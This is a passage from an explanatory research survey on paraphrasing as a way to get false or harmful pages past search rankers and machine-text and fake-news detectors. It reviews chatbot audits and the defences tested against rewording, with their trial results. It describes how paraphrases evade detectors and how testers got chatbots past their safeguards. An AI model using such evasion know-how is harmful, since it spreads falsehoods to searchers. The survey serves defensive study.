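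Wording is only one possible reason for a copy's rank. Google says its main ranking systems mostly assess individual pages but also consider some signals about the whole site, but the rankers in the laboratory experiments scored only the text. To isolate the effect of wording in a live search engine, researchers could find sites that publish both exact copies and reworded articles, and compare how far each kind ranks from its original for the same query. If the exact copies did as well as the reworded articles, rewording would not explain the reworded articles' success.

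### Deceptive sites in chatbot answers

Chatbots that search the web can also cite deceptive pages. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described a test in which ChatGPT answered questions about close US House races. About half of the responses (19) cited a network of sites posing as local news outlets, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

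One of these sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate. Such a small site may have appeared in the answers because few other pages discussed the candidate's policies in detail. A page about a common health question would face much more competition. NPR shows that the sites misled readers about what they were, but not that the articles were false, machine-written or reworded.

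NewsGuard tested chatbots on 19 false stories from a network of 167 sites run by John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom Recorded Future identifies as CopyCop's likely operator. The chatbots debunked the stories in 245 answers, refused to respond in 144, and repeated the stories in others. The test covered only planted stories, though most of the network's pages carry reworded news.

A later NewsGuard audit, from May 2026, put 330 queries to 11 chatbots. According to La Región, they repeated false claims in 15% of their answers to ordinary questions and gave wrong answers 38% of the time when testers tried to get around their safeguards. The audit did not compare answers based on original and reworded versions of the same page, so it doesn't show whether rewording makes chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods.

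## Trials of defences against rewording

Most defences against rewording try to make a detector or ranker depend on something other than a text's exact wording, such as a record of earlier texts, the claim itself or the correct answer to a question. Some work well against reworded machine text, but the trials mostly used ordinary text, and none measured where a paraphrased harmful document ranks in search.

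### Matching a text with a model's past outputs

A company that runs a language model can store everything the model writes. Krishna and colleagues proposed that the company also let people check a text against this store. The system looks for the stored output that is most similar to the text y, and flags y if

max sim(y, yᵢ) > T

where y₁ to y_N are the stored outputs and T is a cut-off. An exact copy has a similarity of 1, and a paraphrase has a lower one. A lower T catches more paraphrases but also flags more human writing that happens to resemble a stored output.

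The trial compared two ways of measuring similarity. One compares embeddings. The other finds the best match with BM25, a word-matching formula, and measures how many words the two texts share. The table shows how many heavily paraphrased answers each method caught when the store held 3,000 answers from the same model. Every method wrongly flagged 1% of human-written answers.

| Method | GPT-2 | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
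|---|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs, shared words | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Stored outputs, embeddings | 87.7% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Watermark | 55.8% | 51.4% | Not tested |
| OpenAI's classifier | 32.7% | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| DetectGPT | 7.6% | 1.5% | 0% |

Comparing shared words worked better than comparing embeddings, even though embeddings should capture meaning better. The paraphrases must have kept many of the original words, so a paraphraser that replaced more of them might evade detection more often.

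Krishna and colleagues also tested larger stores of 15 million outputs each. At the same false-alarm rate, the word-based method detected 97.3% of paraphrases when the outputs resembled passages from books, down from 98.3% with a million outputs. When they resembled Wikipedia, it detected 80.4%, down from 90.0%. A popular chatbot would produce billions of outputs, and the trial doesn't show how far detection would fall at that size. Storage is a smaller problem. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up about 5 terabytes a month.

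The method needs fairly long texts. It caught fewer than 25% of paraphrases when given only their first 20 tokens, and it worked best with 50 or more. A one-line post would probably be too short.

#### Why the model's provider has to cooperate

Only a model's provider has the record of what the model wrote, and that record doesn't cover other providers' models. Nobody keeps a central record for open models, which people can run on their own computers. The operators of the CopyCop propaganda sites probably run open models themselves, so a defence that relies on such records would miss their text.

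A public checking service could also reveal something about other users' private conversations, so Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting it to trusted users, such as teachers. Models sometimes reproduce famous human texts, such as the Gettysburg Address, and the system would then flag the original as machine-written. A provider could reduce such errors by searching the model's training data as well.

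If an attacker rewords text with a company's chatbot, the paraphrase goes into the company's store of chatbot outputs and matches exactly, even if a person wrote the original. If the attacker uses a private model to reword a falsehood that a person wrote, the store contains neither version.

A match also doesn't show whether the text is true. Matching text against a platform's own record of removed falsehoods would avoid that problem without a model provider's help, but Krishna and colleagues didn't test it.

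They argue that the theoretical limit on machine-text detectors proved by Sadasivan and colleagues doesn't apply to their method. That limit concerns what a detector can learn from the words alone. Their method also checks the text against a record of past outputs, so it can identify machine-written text that looks perfectly human.

### Undoing the paraphrase

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, tried to recover the original wording so that existing detectors could recognise it. Their system has three steps:

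1. A classifier decides whether a language model has paraphrased the text.
2. If it has, a second model produces 100 guesses at the original. This model has learned from pairs of paraphrases and originals, much as a translation system learns from pairs of sentences in two languages.
3. The system chooses the guess whose style differs most from the paraphrase and gives it to a machine-text detector.

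In one example, a scientific abstract described "segmenting" brain tumours in scans. The paraphrase changed this to "separating", and the inversion model changed it back. Inversion can work because language models paraphrase in fairly predictable ways.

The inversion model recovers only part of the original wording. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 between machine-written Reddit comments and their paraphrases. It was 0.34 between the original comments and a single guess by the inversion model. For human-written comments, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, because human wording is harder to predict.

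Rivera Soto and colleagues tested the system with seven detectors on three kinds of text, and report an average relative gain in AUROC of 22%. The average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.82. The table shows the values before and after for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Reddit comments | Scientific abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
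| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| RADAR | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.99 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 0.56 to 0.79 | 0.81 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Entropy | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.71 |

Some of the largest relative gains came from poor detectors. Entropy, a simple measure of how predictable the wording is, gained 82% on film reviews but still did worse than Binoculars did without the defence. The better detectors usually improved too, including RADAR, whose developers had already trained it to resist paraphrasing.

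Rivera Soto and colleagues also tried the defence without a separate classifier, judging whether a text was a paraphrase by how much the inversion model changed it. On scientific abstracts, six of the seven detectors did worse with this version of the defence than with no defence.

The system with the classifier worked on unfamiliar subjects. After training on film reviews, it did not lower any detector's AUROC on scientific abstracts, and the same was true when it was trained on abstracts and tested on reviews. There is less evidence about unfamiliar paraphrasers. When GPT-4 paraphrased human-written comments, a single guess raised BLEU from 0.21 to 0.26, but the researchers measured only the wording, not the effect on detectors.

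Inversion could backfire against a paraphraser attack. Rivera Soto and colleagues count a paraphrase of human writing as human, and such paraphrases made up a third of their test texts. If a person wrote the original falsehood, a successful inversion should therefore make a machine-text detector more likely to pass it, so the defence can help only if a machine wrote the original.

#### Giving a detector paraphrased examples

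Another option is to give a detector examples of paraphrased text. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) built a detector that compares the style of a group of texts with a few known examples of a model's writing. In their paraphrasing test, each group contained five short texts, and even light paraphrasing lowered the detection rate.

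They then paraphrased the known examples too, and compared the new texts with both versions. This recovered part of the loss, though they show the amount only in a chart. The trial used a single paraphraser, so it didn't test what happens when the attacker and defender use different ones. The detector also needs several texts from one source, and a platform may not be able to tell which texts share a source.

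### Training detectors to ignore style

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, trained a fake-news detector called SheepDog to give an article the same verdict when only its tone changes.

For every article in the training data, a language model writes two more versions, one in a sober tone and one in a sensational or emotional tone. Let p be the probabilities of "real" and "fake" that SheepDog gives the original, and let p_R and p_F be those it gives the sober and sensational versions. Training reduces two quantities together:

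L_news = CE(p, correct label)

L_style = ½ [KL(p_R, p) + KL(p_F, p)]

Cross-entropy (CE) is large when SheepDog gives the correct label a low probability. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical. If SheepDog rated an angry post about toothpaste as 90% likely to be fake and a calm version as 40%, L_style would be high. SheepDog also learns to predict reasons for distrusting an article, such as a lack of credible sources. A language model listed these reasons for each fake article in the training data.

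To test their detector, SheepDog, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer. Ten existing detectors trained to detect fake news lost between 3 and 32 points of F1. Wu and colleagues report that SheepDog was significantly more robust and that their method also improved detectors built on other language models.

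However, much of the difficulty may come from the disguised real articles, which a paraphraser attack would not include. When Singh and colleagues tested Llama on similar rewrites of one collection, it was correct about 37% of the time when the real articles imitated the National Enquirer, and about 59% when they imitated The Sun. The fake articles imitated the same two reputable outlets in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from the real ones. A defence could therefore do well on this kind of test largely by recognising disguised real articles.

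#### Later versions of the idea

*FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the events an article describes, so that the writing style has less influence on the verdict. The researchers report better accuracy and robustness than existing methods on two collections. The extraction step could introduce errors. If it reduced both "cures pimples" and "may help with pimples" to the same event, the detector could no longer distinguish a firm claim from a cautious one.

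*Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) applies similar training to video captions, using neutral, formal and sensational rewrites. When the researchers removed the rewrites, performance fell on both datasets. They take this as a sign that the rewrites make the detector more robust, but testing it on reworded captions would give more direct evidence. They also suggest that real captions keep matching their videos after rewording, while the match varies more for fake ones. If so, a detector could reword a caption itself and use the variation as a clue.

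A detector might also learn to ignore only the styles it saw in training. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the detector trains on SheepDog's sober and sensational rewrites, then judges articles that GPT-4o has rewritten to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. The researchers checked some of these rewrites by hand and found that they generally kept the main claims.

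A detector can be consistent without being accurate. If it passed every version of the claim that toothpaste cures pimples, it would be consistent but wrong each time. Training on rewrites can stop a detector from relying on tone, but it still needs evidence that the claim is false.

### Rewarding correct and credible pages

A ranker has the same problem, because relevance alone doesn't separate helpful pages from harmful ones. Vera, an earlier ranking system, addressed this on the TREC health collections by rewarding pages for a correct stance and for credibility. In its simplest form, such a ranker could calculate

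score = relevance + w × stance

where stance is 1 for a page on the correct side and −1 for one on the wrong side, and w sets how much this matters. Suppose a harmful page has a relevance of 0.90 and a helpful one 0.80. With w = 0.1, the harmful page drops to 0.80 and the helpful one rises to 0.90.

A faithful paraphrase has the same stance as its original, so a defence that penalises pages by stance should penalise both equally. This defence works only if the system has the correct answer and can identify a page's stance. A stance classifier that relied on typical phrases could misclassify a paraphrase, just as a fake-news detector can.

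Ranking pages by credibility is probably a weaker safeguard against this attack. The harmful pages that Bigdeli and colleagues paraphrased already looked credible, so a ranker that favoured credible-looking pages might have raised many of them. GPT-4o could also make a crude page look more professional by rewording it.

Other defences look for signs of manipulation in a page. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber (2025) tested several against attacks that insert harmful text or query words into a passage: a classifier for manipulated passages, extra training for rankers, and more cautious instructions for language models that judge relevance. These defences often made search less effective, and some penalised legitimate documents.

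Defences that look for inserted text may not help much against paraphrasing, which doesn't need to insert anything. Tamber cites earlier work in which classifiers became less accurate on kinds of attack they hadn't seen in training. Filters that remove text with unusually high perplexity are also unlikely to help, because LLM paraphrases tend to have low perplexity.

### Removing the preference for machine wording

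Huang and colleagues nearly removed source bias by changing the irrelevant passages in a ranker's training data, but the resulting ranker was less accurate than those trained on harder examples.

Their other method changes the embeddings and needs no retraining. They took human passages and their machine rewordings, subtracted each human embedding from its machine counterpart, and averaged the differences. This gives a direction n, scaled to a length of 1, that points from human wording towards machine wording. For each passage embedding v, they then calculated

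v′ = v − (v · n) n

which removes the part of v that lies along n. If v were the point (3, 2) on a map and n pointed north, v′ would be (3, 0).

They estimated n using 1,100 pairs of passages from collections other than the one they were testing. The table shows the average preference on five datasets. Negative values mean that machine text ranked higher.

| Ranker | Before | After | Share of the preference left |
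|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.093 | −0.009 | 10% |
| RetroMAE | −0.123 | −0.059 | 48% |
| coCondenser | −0.142 | −0.074 | 52% |
| TAS-B | −0.150 | −0.098 | 65% |
| DRAGON | −0.105 | −0.070 | 67% |

Llama 2 had written the machine passages. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with passages by Qwen3, a newer model, the method still reduced the preference in 23 of 25 combinations of ranker and dataset.

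Removing the direction from human to machine wording could also remove some of the information that helps a ranker find good results, because it partly overlaps with the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages. The method also needs a separate embedding for each document, so it wouldn't work directly on MonoBERT or MonoT5, which process the query and document together.

#### Why less source bias doesn't demote false claims

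Source bias concerns a text's wording, not its truth. For example, a ranker might add 0.03 to the score of every machine-reworded page, and a correction would remove that bonus.

| Page | With the bonus | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, human-written | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Helpful, reworded | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Harmful, human-written | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Harmful, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The harmful pages still rank first after the correction. It removes a paraphrase's ranking advantage over its original, including when the paraphrase is an accurate page that someone has polished with a chatbot. There may have been little advantage to remove from harmful health pages, since GPT-4o's paraphrases of them often ranked no better than the originals.

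### Which texts the researchers used

| Defence | Text in the trials | What the trials measured |
|---|---|---|
| Matching stored outputs | Paraphrased machine text | Detection of machine text |
| Paraphrase inversion | Paraphrased human and machine text | Detection of machine text |
| Paraphrased examples | Paraphrased machine text | Detection of machine text |
| Training to ignore style | Real and fake news in new styles | Detection of fake news |
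| Rewarding stance and credibility | TREC health pages | Search ranking |
| Defences against inserted text | Passages with inserted text | Search ranking and relevance scores |
| Reducing source bias | Ordinary passages and machine rewordings | Search ranking |

The texts in the fake-news trials most closely resemble those of a paraphraser attack, but the trials didn't involve a ranking. Vera ranked harmful health pages, but it predates the paraphrases that Bigdeli and colleagues made from them. Amirshahi and colleagues used those paraphrases to test the protective effect of helpful documents, but they measured AI answers, not search ranking.

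In a direct test, researchers could rank the released paraphrases alongside the originals and the helpful pages, with and without a reward for correct stance, and compare the Mean Help-Defeat Rates. Suppose the rate started at 50% for both the originals and the paraphrases, and the reward lowered it to 20% for the originals but only to 40% for the paraphrases. If the paraphrases still made the same claims, the new wording would be causing errors in the part of the system that judges stance.
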